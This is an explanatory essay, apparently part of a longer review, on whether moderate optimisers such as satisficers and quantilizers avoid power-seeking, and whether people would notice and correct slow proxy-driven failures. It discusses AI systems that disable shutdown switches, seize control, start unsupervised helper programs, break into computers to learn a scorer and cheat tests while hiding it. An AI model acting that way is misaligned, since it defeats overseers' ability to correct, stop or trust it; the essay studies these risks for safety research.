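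However, building an AI that optimises harder is risky for the builder. Salib and Goldstein describe an argument that Salib made in 2024: an AI that creates a more powerful one can't be sure that the new AI will share its goals, a problem people already face. A satisficer that can safely buy a box of paperclips would be taking a risk if it built a superintelligence to get them instead. This argument is weaker if the agent can copy itself and change only the rule it uses to choose actions, since the copy would then keep the original goal.

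### Never quite certain

In Bostrom's story, an AI with the goal of making a million paperclips takes over the solar system to check its count. *Superintelligence 12*, which summarises a chapter of his book *Superintelligence*, gives a version with only ten paperclips. Bostrom calls this infrastructure profusion, because the agent turns most resources into equipment for its goal, however small the goal is.

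This applies only to an agent that maximises the probability of success and loses nothing by checking. It doesn't apply to Armstrong's satisficer, which places no value on further certainty once it is 90 per cent sure of its ten paperclips. Suppose an agent is 99 per cent sure, and each check removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt. The first check adds 0.9 percentage points of certainty, the second 0.09 and the third 0.009. If the agent counts each check as a loss of 0.01 points, it stops after two. If the loss is a hundred times smaller, it stops after four, and if there is no loss, it never stops.

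A small penalty for using resources is therefore enough to end the checking in this example. But designers have to define resource use, and their definition is itself a proxy. An agent that counts only its own electricity might use other people's, or start a separate program whose consumption it doesn't count.

Another obvious repair, requiring that the satisficer's expected score never fall below the threshold in future, can also go wrong. In the discussion under his post, Armstrong points out that such an agent could blind itself or switch itself off once it reached the threshold, because its estimate could never fall if it received no new information.

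Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* gives some general support to the idea that rational agents seek certainty. Gallow used decision theory to study agents whose desires are chosen at random, and found that they are biased towards choices that leave less to chance and towards keeping their present desires. However, a bias towards certainty is much weaker than an obsession with it. According to Salib and Goldstein, Gallow found "grains of truth" in the idea that different goals lead to the same dangerous methods, but thought the claim that catastrophe is the default result was vastly overstated.

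### People who might interrupt

An agent with a limited goal can also come into conflict with people who might stop it. Suppose an AI has to keep a greenhouse at 20 degrees for a year, and there is a 5 per cent chance that somebody will switch it off during that time. An agent that maximises the probability of success can gain up to five percentage points by disabling the switch. A satisficer with a threshold of 90 per cent doesn't need to do so, because its probability of success is already 95 per cent. But if its threshold were 97 per cent, it would have to make a shutdown less likely by interfering with the switch or with the people.

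Yudkowsky and Soares make this point on a larger scale in *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?* An AI that needs only one solar system may still treat people as a threat, because they could build another superintelligence that would compete for it. Even if it doesn't, it would start from Earth, and the most direct way to get what it needs might make the planet uninhabitable. An AI that must keep one car red could always do more to guard the car against anyone with blue paint.

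A commenter on Armstrong's post draws the opposite conclusion from the same facts. Seizing control provokes opposition and may fail, so an agent with modest needs might do better to make small requests that people will grant. Which strategy is better depends on how much the agent would gain from taking control and how likely it is to succeed.

### Turner's results on power

Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) argued for *instrumental convergence*, the thesis that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. People usually illustrate this thesis with maximisers. Alex Turner's *Satisficers Tend To Seek Power* (2021) extended a mathematical version of it to many other kinds of agent.

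His argument uses a property called *retargetability*. A decision procedure is retargetable if changing its goal can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. Suppose an agent can accept shutdown, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. Each goal assigns the scores 10, 6, 3 and 0 to the four outcomes in a different order, so there are 24 possible goals. A maximiser accepts shutdown under the 6 goals that give shutdown a score of 10 and stays on under the other 18.

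Suppose the agent is instead a satisficer that accepts any outcome scoring at least 5 and picks at random among those. Under 12 of the goals, shutdown isn't acceptable, so the agent always stays on. Under the other 12, it stays on half the time. On average it stays on 75 per cent of the time, the same as the maximiser. Making the agent less ambitious has changed its behaviour under particular goals but not how often it stays on across all of them.

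Turner proves more generally that if one set of outcomes contains n copies of another, at least n times as many goals favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. Here, staying on leads to three outcomes and shutdown leads to one, so at least three times as many goals favour staying on. The result covers procedures whose choices depend only on the expected scores of the available outcomes, including satisficers that choose at random and quantilizers that start from an even base distribution.

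The theorem counts goals without showing how likely training is to produce each one. If developers train an agent to accept shutdown, it may well end up with one of the six goals that favour shutdown. Nor does the theorem show that an agent would harm anyone by staying on. "Power" here means access to more outcomes, which might be harmless, such as being able to use a second printer.

The result also depends on treating the outcomes alike, which a good base distribution doesn't do. Suppose a quantilizer in our example starts from human conduct that accepts shutdown 97 per cent of the time and reaches each of the other three outcomes 1 per cent of the time. With q = 0.1, by our arithmetic, it stays on 15 per cent of the time on average across the 24 goals, and at most 30 per cent under any one of them. The average is well above the human rate of 3 per cent but far below 75 per cent. The theorem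 also doesn't cover an agent that uses a separate safety test to choose among acceptable plans, as Heitzig and his colleagues want theirs to do.

Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* challenges the appeal to instrumental convergence more broadly. As Bostrom states the thesis, certain means would raise an agent's chances of achieving many different goals. But an agent could agree that more money would help it and still not rob a bank, because the robbery might fail or make it lose something it values more.

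### When is it worth taking control?

Value fragility, the claim that a future shaped by slightly wrong values would be almost worthless, is mainly about what the world would be like after an AI took control. Whether an AI has an incentive to take control is a separate question. Even an AI with excellent values might have one if it could improve the world faster by running it, and people might even like the result. An AI with terrible values might have no such incentive if an attempt would probably fail and it could get most of what it wants by cooperating.

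To see what moderation changes, let successful control be worth 1 to the AI, a failed attempt 0, and its best peaceful option B. The attempt itself may also have a cost c, for example because the AI dislikes lying or hurting people. If the attempt succeeds with probability p, an agent that maximises expected value makes it only if

p − c > B

| Value of the best peaceful option (B) | Chance of success needed if c = 0 | Chance of success needed if c = 0.05 |
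|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | above 1% | above 6% |
| 0.50 | above 50% | above 55% |
| 0.90 | above 90% | above 95% |
| 0.99 | above 99% | no chance is high enough |

An AI that wants every galaxy for its project is near the top of the table, because people would leave it only a tiny share. An AI that can get 99 per cent of what it values from one power station is in the last row. Limited goals therefore greatly weaken an AI's incentive to take control if the attempt might fail or would have serious drawbacks for the AI. If success is certain and there are no drawbacks, the incentive remains, because control is worth more than the best peaceful option in every row, though only slightly more in the last.

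Value fragility can still affect an AI's incentive to take control, because the AI also has to judge a future run by *people*. If its values differ slightly from ours and we optimise for ours to the extreme, it may regard our future as almost worthless, which puts the AI in the first row. It would have less to lose by leaving people in charge if they optimised less extremely or credibly promised it a share.

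Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes something similar for much weaker systems. Its main case is an AI that mostly wants to help and couldn't plausibly overpower its developers, but wants high scores so much that it does sloppy safety work and games the tests. If the developers satisfied that desire, the AI might concentrate on the work itself. The post still treats avoiding unintended motives as the first line of defence. In the table's terms, it proposes raising B where that takes few resources.

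### One unlimited preference

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that an AI's goals as a whole would be limited. People's desire for oxygen is limited, since a diver who runs out of air will fight to reach the surface but nobody on land hoards oxygen. The wish to improve the world has no limit, so a person with both preferences will always want something more. They argue that an AI with many complicated goals is likely to have at least one that it can never fully satisfy, and that it would use the rest of the universe for that one.

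Yudkowsky and Soares are right that adding a limited goal to an unlimited one gives an unlimited total. But the strength of the incentive depends on how much the unlimited part is worth. An AI that gets 99 per cent of its potential value from its limited goals and 1 per cent from the galaxies is in the last row of the table. It would like the galaxies but would accept almost no risk to get them. Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind a superintelligence for which success is almost certain and takes little effort, so even a preference worth 1 per cent is enough to make it try. The dispute is therefore largely about how easily such an AI could succeed.

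A reviewer of the book in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, counts this question among three that Yudkowsky and Soares leave unsettled. The others are how hard alignment is and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman AI. The reviewer concludes that the book's central thesis remains unproven.

A goal with several limited parts might exclude more harmful plans. A commenter on Armstrong's post suggested that an AI required to reach acceptable levels of hundreds of things people care about would find it hard to neglect the rest completely, because all these things are so closely connected. Armstrong replied that such an agent is formally equivalent to an ordinary satisficer, since designers can combine the requirements into a single score, the smallest margin by which any requirement is met.

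The requirements could help or harm, depending on whether exploits can fake them. Suppose a plan has to meet ten independent requirements, and half of all ordinary plans meet each one. Only one ordinary plan in 1,024 meets them all. If one plan in 1,000 is an exploit that fakes every measurement, about half of the acceptable plans are exploits. Adding requirements that exploits can fake therefore makes a satisficer more dangerous, because it mostly removes ordinary plans. If even one requirement reliably rules out exploits, none of the acceptable plans are exploits.

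### Limits on time and scope

Grace points out that an agent has reason to transform the universe only if its goal puts enough weight on the distant future. Someone who cares most about winning their current timed chess game shouldn't spend the time getting rich to invest in better chess. People plan years ahead but rarely a hundred years, so developers may have little economic reason to give an AI very long-term goals. She grants that training for short-term goals might still produce long-term ones.

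A deadline removes an agent's incentive to gather resources for use after it. But the agent can do a lot of damage in a short time, and it has no reason to clean up afterwards. If it starts a helper program to meet the deadline, it has no reason to switch the helper off once the deadline passes. Another commenter on Armstrong's post thought this was the real problem with satisficers, because the simplest way to satisfy them often involves a helper that gathers resources and may keep running unsupervised. Designers would therefore have to apply the time limit to everything the agent starts as well as to the agent itself.

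Limits on scope have the same weakness. An agent that is allowed to act only inside one computer account can still do harm by sending a persuasive email from it.

### How strong is the pressure?

In each of these arguments, something creates pressure towards stronger optimisation. Grace accepts that such pressures may exist but asks how strong they are, and how goal-directed an AI would have to be before it became dangerous. Nobody has measured either quantity, so we can't conclude from the pressure alone that disaster will follow within any particular time.

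She describes a spectrum that starts with a thermostat. A better thermostat might also operate the windows. The system at the far end will buy research, influence your culture and build a mining empire to keep your room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit. Systems near the beginning, which she calls weak pseudo-agents, can promote a goal without looking for new ways to achieve it. For example, a household robot might consist of an enormous number of rules such as "if the body is in the hallway, move north". It could tidy the house reliably but would have no tendency to become a better optimiser, because none of its rules would lead it to think about improving itself.

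Some people argue that inconsistent agents will correct themselves, since inconsistency wastes opportunities, and so become more like maximisers. Grace replies that the corrections needn't work. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. If it notices that it is inconsistent about oranges and pears and decides to value them equally, its preferences will still be circular. She suspects that such corrections are rarer than those that make an agent more consistent, but says she doesn't know.

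Yudkowsky and Soares think the pressure is strong because of how planning works. Developers could train an AI on tasks that penalise it for trying too hard or persisting too long, although that would be expensive. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that the result would be "a surface patch", which would fail once the same AI had to be capable enough to cure cancer. In their view, a mind that pushes the world in some direction has a simple and stable structure, and training is unlikely to find the more complicated structure of a mind that pushes only a little and never builds anything that pushes harder.

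They support this prediction with a general lesson they draw from past research, not with a measurement. Grace's robot is a counterexample only for routine jobs. It couldn't find a cure for cancer, because somebody would first have to write the rules for finding one. Her account is therefore most convincing for work that needs the least optimisation, while theirs is most convincing for work that nobody yet knows how to do.

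### Idealised agents and trained ones

Armstrong's argument concerns a satisficer that has an explicit score and threshold and can rewrite its own code. It doesn't apply directly to language models, which have no such threshold. An agent would also keep checking its paperclips endlessly only if it consistently valued every tiny gain in probability, and Salib and Goldstein find it hard to imagine a current language model counting its user's paperclips until it had consumed the world. Turner's theorem could cover a trained model, since different training can redirect it, but the model's goals would come from its training rather than from an even spread over all possible goals.

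The argument about building a stronger optimiser does apply to trained agents, in a more ordinary form. A language model that works as a programmer can write a short script that generates 10,000 candidate solutions and keeps the one with the highest score. In our earlier example, where one candidate in 1,000 is an exploit, the script would almost certainly choose an exploit. The model could still be a very moderate optimiser, because human programmers often write such scripts, so writing one would barely add to its KL divergence. A limit on the model's outputs doesn't limit the search that those outputs start. Designers would have to limit the model's tools as well, or judge the harm of the base distribution by what its scripts do when they run.

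Training can also remove moderation without any decision by the agent. Suppose a model stops at its first answer half of the time and passes 80 per cent of its tests when it does. The other half of the time it keeps working and passes 90 per cent. If each round of training multiplies the frequency of each habit by its pass rate, then rescales the frequencies to total 100 per cent, the model will keep working 91 per cent of the time after 20 rounds. Developers could reverse this by penalising extra effort enough. But on the hardest tasks the first answer would rarely pass, so a penalty large enough to preserve moderation there would also remove most of the successes.

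### Pressure from developers and competitors

Even if a moderate agent never changed itself, its developers might change it. Anyone who controls a quantilizer's software can make it optimise harder by reducing a single number, q, from 0.1 to 0.001. Yudkowsky and Soares expect companies to avoid lazy AI because the industry is competitive. Users don't want an assistant that is lazy about their requests, and the company wants it to work hard at keeping them engaged.

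Grace sees incentives both for and against making AI strongly goal-directed. The main commercial reason to give an AI goals is that it can then work out how to achieve them, so its user doesn't have to. But if strong optimisers tend to produce results their users didn't intend, users have a reason to buy weaker ones. Similarly, employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. People also can't easily verify what an AI values, so they may give important jobs to a less goal-directed system even if it performs slightly worse. Grace expects the market to settle on a level of goal-directedness well short of the maximum.

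She adds that this level is probably still too high for society, because some of the side effects harm people other than the user. In the earlier example, each exploit has a true value of −10 and comparing about 35 candidates is best. If a company bears only a tenth of the harm from exploits, we calculate that it does best by comparing about 100, which lowers the average true value for everyone from 1.7 to 1.3. A company that compared only 35 would earn less than its rivals, although its product would be better for the world.

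If the company were liable for the full harm, its best choice would return to 35. Customers can exert the same pressure only if they notice the harm and can trace it to the product. They are more likely to notice a failed order than a small loss spread across millions of people.

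## Would people notice a slow drift and correct it?

If a flawed proxy does its damage gradually, people should have time to change the proxy or switch the system off. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thinks they may fail to use that time. The first part of his essay *What failure looks like* (2019) describes many useful systems pursuing measurable goals while people gradually lose the ability to steer society. He presents this in place of the usual story, in which a powerful and malicious AI takes its makers by surprise.

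### Getting what can be measured

Christiano compares persuading Bob to vote for Alice with helping Bob work out whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants. Someone can persuade Bob by trying many approaches and keeping whichever works, but can't use trial and error to help him, because no quick measurement shows whether the help succeeded. Similarly, it is easier to reduce reported crime than to prevent crime, and easier to raise people's reported satisfaction than to help them live well. Institutions already favour the measurable goals, and machine learning widens the gap because it can search through a huge number of strategies as long as the results can be scored.

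In Christiano's story, each proxy is useful at first. A police force that aims for fewer complaints and a stronger sense of security may begin by preventing crime, but it later finds that hiding its failures and suppressing complaints improves the figures more. Companies raise profits by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Investors who want to do good with the money end up surrounded by advisers who only persuade them that they are doing good. People then judge the systems by the same figures the systems have learned to improve.

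A milder version has already happened without advanced AI. *Clarifying "What failure looks like"* (Clarke, 2020) describes CompStat, a system that American police departments use to track crime and that influences officers' pay and promotion. Cities became much safer at first, but officers then began to under-report crime. In one year, New York's recorded crime was down 80 per cent, while officers said in interviews that the real fall was about 40 per cent. Clarke's source is a podcast, so the figures are rough. Crime had fallen a great deal even by the officers' account, but Clarke thinks the pressure to meet targets may have left cities less safe than they would otherwise have been.

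### Many weak optimisers

Many small steps of optimisation can cause this kind of failure without a maximiser. Suppose a shop shows its customers two versions of a web page and keeps the one that sells more. By the best-of-n formula, that is only about 0.2 nats of optimisation, and neither version becomes more than twice as likely as before. But if each test starts from the last winner, 50 tests in a row can make a particular sequence of changes up to 2⁵⁰ (about a million billion) times as likely. The page may end up with the sort of tricks that a much stronger optimiser would find, even though nobody in the shop tried to maximise sales.

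The accumulation depends on managers using the same measure throughout. If they switched to an unrelated measure after every five tests, selecting on any one measure could make a sequence of changes at most 32 times as likely as it would be without selection.

Christiano expects that for a while people will notice problems, improve the proxies and restrict the worst abuses. But as the world becomes more complicated, correcting proxies becomes too hard for unaided human reasoning. People then hand that job to AI systems as well, which also need something measurable to aim at.

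### How bad would the result be?

Christiano expects people to get richer for some time, and thoughtful people to disagree about whether things are going well. In his scenario, by the time humanity spreads to other stars, today's human values are one influence among many, and not an especially strong one. They still have some influence, so the outcome is not proxy-dominated.

Clarke points out that the story doesn't specify how bad the outcome would be, and lists four possibilities. People might slowly die out, as some insect species are doing now. They might live without disease or ageing but have no real freedom, and spend their time in addictive, unrewarding virtual worlds. They might be better off than today but have only 1 per cent of the resources humanity could have had. Or they might correct the proxies along the way and lead fairly good lives. The first two are worse than the present,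 while the others only fall short of the best attainable future. Clarke thinks Christiano had the 1 per cent case in mind, but doesn't see why it is the most likely.

Donald Hobson, commenting on Clarke's post, expects much worse in the long run. He argues that most measurable goals, if systems pursue them hard enough, lead to a universe full of tiny smiling faces or something equally worthless. A law-enforcement AI might start with education programmes and end by rewiring people's brains so that they always obey. He accepts that decades of slow decline could come first.

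Hobson's argument applies only if the systems eventually optimise very strongly. But his point that averaging many badly chosen goals doesn't produce human values also holds for moderate systems. Having many different proxies protects a feature only if at least one of them includes it. If privacy is hard to measure, the police, the shops and the legislature may all neglect it, and competition between them won't restore it.

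### Why people might not step in

*Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, a post from December 2019, raises three objections to the idea that Christiano's slow failure is likely enough to worry about, but doesn't claim that any of them is decisive. Clarke addresses the related question of why people wouldn't stop the trend before it was too late, and describes five obstacles.

Even if people notice the drift, competition can stop them from correcting it, since anyone who gives up a useful system falls behind those who keep it. Lobbying by people who profit from the systems can also prevent correction. Clarke gives the example of Facebook, which spent $17 million lobbying the American government in 2019, when regulators were trying to introduce new rules.

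People may also be unsure whether anything is wrong. Those who think things are fine can point to rising figures for income, health and satisfaction, while those who disagree may have only a vague feeling that life could be better.

Dependence makes correction harder even for people who agree that something is wrong. Clarke expects that if research showed that using electricity would make the distant future worse, people would modify the network and dispute the research, but not give up electricity. If AI systems did most of the work of doctors and lawyers, many medical and law schools would close, and few people would have the skills to take over. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI risk, Christiano compared this to delegating work to 100 billion employees. In that scenario, nobody has another way to get the work done, and nearly all of the workers are AI systems whose goals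 conflict with reversing the change.

Clarke's last obstacle is opposition from the systems themselves. A system's score usually falls if somebody switches it off, so it may act to prevent this. How far it goes depends on how general it is. A program that minimises each day's complaints to the police would gain nothing from a long advertising campaign against complaining, but it might still give better protection to people who don't complain.

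Clarke supports the argument with the history of New Zealand, where each Māori tribe gained from selling land to the British for guns and metal tools, and tribes without guns suffered terribly in the Musket Wars. About 540 chiefs signed the Māori version of the Treaty of Waitangi, although they knew it would bring more settlers. The British later broke promises, confiscated land and waged war, and by 1872 they had much of the control over the country's future.

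However, Clarke chose cases in which people corrected the problem late or not at all, and he suggests looking for cases in which they succeeded. In one such case, governments agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, although companies profited from them. Scientists could measure the damage and knew its cause, and manufacturers could develop substitutes.

Rohin Shah, another commenter on Clarke's post, thinks dependence and opposition are the main reasons to expect permanent failure. But he thinks AI systems may be easier to inspect than people. He expects that as long as correction is still possible, they will replace individual workers, not whole institutions, and will communicate in ordinary language. A third commenter replied that we can ask a newspaper editor why an article is on the front page, but can't ask Facebook's algorithm why it showed somebody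 a post. People can now ask a language model such questions, but the answers may not be reliable. Neth cites research in which language models cheated on programming and problem-solving tasks and hid it.

### Recommender systems

Recommender systems, which choose the posts and videos that people see online, are the closest existing case. Their designers want people to spend their time well, but clicks and viewing time are far easier to measure. In a passage quoted by Clarke, Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible* argues that people with extreme political views click more predictably, so an algorithm that maximises clicks can raise its score by making its users more extreme. If Russell is right, such an algorithm changes the people whose reactions are supposed to guide it.

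Studies of these effects have had mixed results. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking algorithm with a chronological feed. The algorithm showed people more emotional posts and more posts hostile to the other political side, and readers said these posts made them feel worse about that side. Users also said they did not prefer the political posts the algorithm picked for them.

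Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) report the main null result in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?* They gave some consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 American election. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they saw less abusive language. But their political polarisation and knowledge did not change significantly.

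This counts against the stronger forms of Russell's claim, at least over three months. It doesn't rule out slower effects, or effects on everyone at once. The participants' friends still had the usual feed, and politicians and newspapers still had reason to write for the algorithm. If the algorithm had made public debate angrier over ten years, both groups would have been affected, and comparing them would not have revealed the change.

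Milli and colleagues also examined an obvious correction, ranking posts by what users say they want to see. This reduced angry and hostile content, but it may also have shown people more of what they already agreed with. Because a correction may introduce a new fault, designers would have to keep checking.

### Changing the proxy along the way

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse this kind of repeated correction in their model of limited resources. Without correction, optimising a fixed, incomplete proxy eventually drives the features it omits to their minimum values. With correction, a person checks the state of the world at regular intervals and each time keeps the proxy, replaces it or switches the agent off.

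The method builds on Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result that an efficient agent reliably does good within some region around its starting point if its proxy is made of the features that currently matter most. The person can therefore let the agent improve things a little, choose a new proxy before the agent leaves the region, and repeat. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that true value keeps rising until there is no longer a clear set of most valuable features.

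The guarantee depends on how far the agent moves between checks. We again use Neth's world of happiness and beauty, which is worth 6 at its starting point of (2, 4) and could be worth at most 6.64. The first proxy is happiness alone, because resources put into happiness do four times as much good as resources put into beauty. The table shows what we calculated the person would find at the first check.

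| Happiness gained before the first check | True value at the check |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.34 |
| 1.0 | 6.58 |
| 2.0 | 6.00 |
| 2.2 | 4.90 |

If the person checks after every half unit and switches to whichever feature matters more at that point, the world is worth at least 6.37 at every later check. If the agent moves two units between checks, it passes the best point and cancels the whole gain before the next check. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore require the agent not to change the world too fast for people to react. They also require it not to interfere with people's ability to change the proxy.

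Moderation slows change only if the agent acts through many small steps. A quantilizer that picks a whole plan from the top tenth could still pick one that changes everything in a day.

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, reaching the best attainable state also requires that the agent can hold constant every feature the proxy leaves out. The person then gives the agent a proxy made up of the features that matter most and least at that moment, and the agent moves resources from the least important to the most important. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that holding a large and unknown set of features constant is hard.

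Neth objects that the method requires people to measure what they couldn't measure in the first place. Different features have to enter the proxy at different times, so people must be able to measure all of them. They must also know how much each feature contributes to true value in every state. If they could do both, it isn't clear why they would use a proxy. He also rejects the Compactness condition, which the result relies on.

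This is a strong objection to the guarantee but a weaker one to the practice. At (2, 4), a person who misjudged the relative importance of happiness by a factor of three would still choose the right proxy. The two features become harder to rank as the world approaches the best point, but a small step in the wrong direction also does less harm there. Rough judgement may therefore be enough for features that people have thought of, but it doesn't help with a feature that nobody has listed.

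### Stopping when things get worse

Neth proposes a less demanding rule, "chill optimization". People build the best proxy they can and let the system optimise it. If life seems to be getting worse overall, they stop the system and look for a better proxy. They only need to know whether true value is rising or falling, not how to measure it. The rule doesn't guarantee the best outcome, or even an improvement, because true value may fall from the start. Neth finds the rule plausible for public policy, though he notes that laws and institutions may keep a failing policy going.

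But people often don't know whether things are getting worse, and harm can take time to appear. Suppose a system adds one point of true value a month for ten months and then removes one point a month. If people learn about each month's result six months late, they will stop the system in month 16, when only 4 of the 10 points are left. If the delay is a year, they will stop it in month 22, with the world 2 points worse off than at the start. If the system followed the same path at a fifth of the speed, it would peak in month 50, and a year's delay would lose only 2.4 of the 10 points.

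A slow decline also takes longer to distinguish from ordinary variation, but it does less harm before people notice it. Suppose people's monthly estimates of true value contain random errors with a standard deviation of 3 points. By our calculation, a decline of 1 point a month takes about 8 months to notice, by which time true value has fallen 8 points. A decline of 0.2 points a month takes about 23 months to notice, but true value has fallen only 4.6 points by then.

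People can notice a slow drift only if they keep comparing the present with the original level. Someone who compares each month only with the one before would rarely notice a change of 0.2 points when the measurement error is 3 points. People who grew up after the decline began may regard its results as normal. If the system can influence the figures, collecting more of them won't help.

Clarke is unsure whether fast or slow change is more dangerous. If change is very fast, the first warning may be the final catastrophe, but if it is very slow, people may ignore the warnings or never receive any. *What failure looks like* adds that people who are good at fixing small failures may never see the medium-sized failures that would persuade them to act.

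People could correctly judge that things are getting worse and still not know the cause. Neth points out that a natural disaster could lower true value while the system was doing good, so people might switch off something useful. They could also leave a harmful system running because economic growth hid the harm it was doing.

### Learning while the system runs

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund and colleagues suggest that an agent should keep learning what people want after it starts work. Designers could respond to its behaviour, and the agent could ask about outcomes it was unsure of and learn about people's wishes from its surroundings. Their theorem that a safe proxy contains a huge amount of information assumes that designers supply all of it beforehand.

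In the earlier example of a million groups of outcomes, the designers needed about 4 million bits because they didn't know which group the agent would be able to reach. If the agent could find that out first and then ask about that group alone, about 4 bits would be enough by the same calculation. But it would have to ask before it acted, because people can't learn from a mistake that ends their ability to respond. They would also have to recognise a bad outcome from a description of it. Marklund and colleagues leave open when continual updating would avoid catastrophe.

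### What correction requires

People can correct a harmful system if the harm is visible, appears soon enough, can be traced to the system and can be reversed, and if the system lets them stop it. The table applies these conditions to a car with faulty brakes, a recommender system and the late stage of Christiano's story.

| Condition | Faulty brakes | Recommender system | Late stage of Christiano's story |
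|---|---|---|---|
| Visible harm | Yes, crashes | Partly | Hardly, because the systems shape what people see |
| Appears soon | Usually | Some effects do, and slow ones are uncertain | No |
| Traceable | Yes, engineers can examine the car | Difficult, because much else changes too | Very difficult |
| Reversible | A recall protects other drivers | The company can change the ranking, but not past effects | Only at enormous expense, because society depends on the systems |
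| Accepts being stopped | Yes | The program does, but its owner may object | No |

These conditions can partly make up for one another. Late discovery matters less if people can completely undo the harm, but it may be fatal if they can't, even when the other conditions are met.

The last condition matters for every remedy, because nobody can change the proxy of a system that resists being changed. Neth thinks it is arguably easier to get AI systems to accept shutdown than to build the best proxy for every situation. He mentions some evidence that current language models resist shutdown, but says it is unclear how much of this is role-play.

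### Obvious failures and quiet ones

Whether people notice and correct a failure depends greatly on what kind of failure it is. Suppose that an AI agent, during a test of its abilities, breaks into another company's computers to find out how the test's scorer works. The victim notices within days and complains, investigators trace the attack to the agent, and the developer stops training until it has repaired the barriers that failed. Correction works in this case, even if some of the damage is permanent, because the harm is visible, appears quickly and can be traced to its source, and because the agent doesn't resist being stopped.

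Suppose the agent learns the same things about the scorer without breaking in anywhere. It can then score well without doing the work the score is meant to measure, and people lose one of their ways of noticing that something is wrong. Nobody complains, because the only visible change is that the agent's scores improve.

If a developer stopped training after the break-in, that would show that it accepts delays when a failure is obvious. It would be much weaker evidence that the developer would withdraw a popular product whose users were slowly losing something the developer didn't measure.

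Clarke suggests preparing for a slow failure by describing its early warning signs in advance and setting up institutions that are likely to respond to them. If people agreed beforehand on what counts as a warning, they would find it harder to explain one away while the usual figures were still rising.
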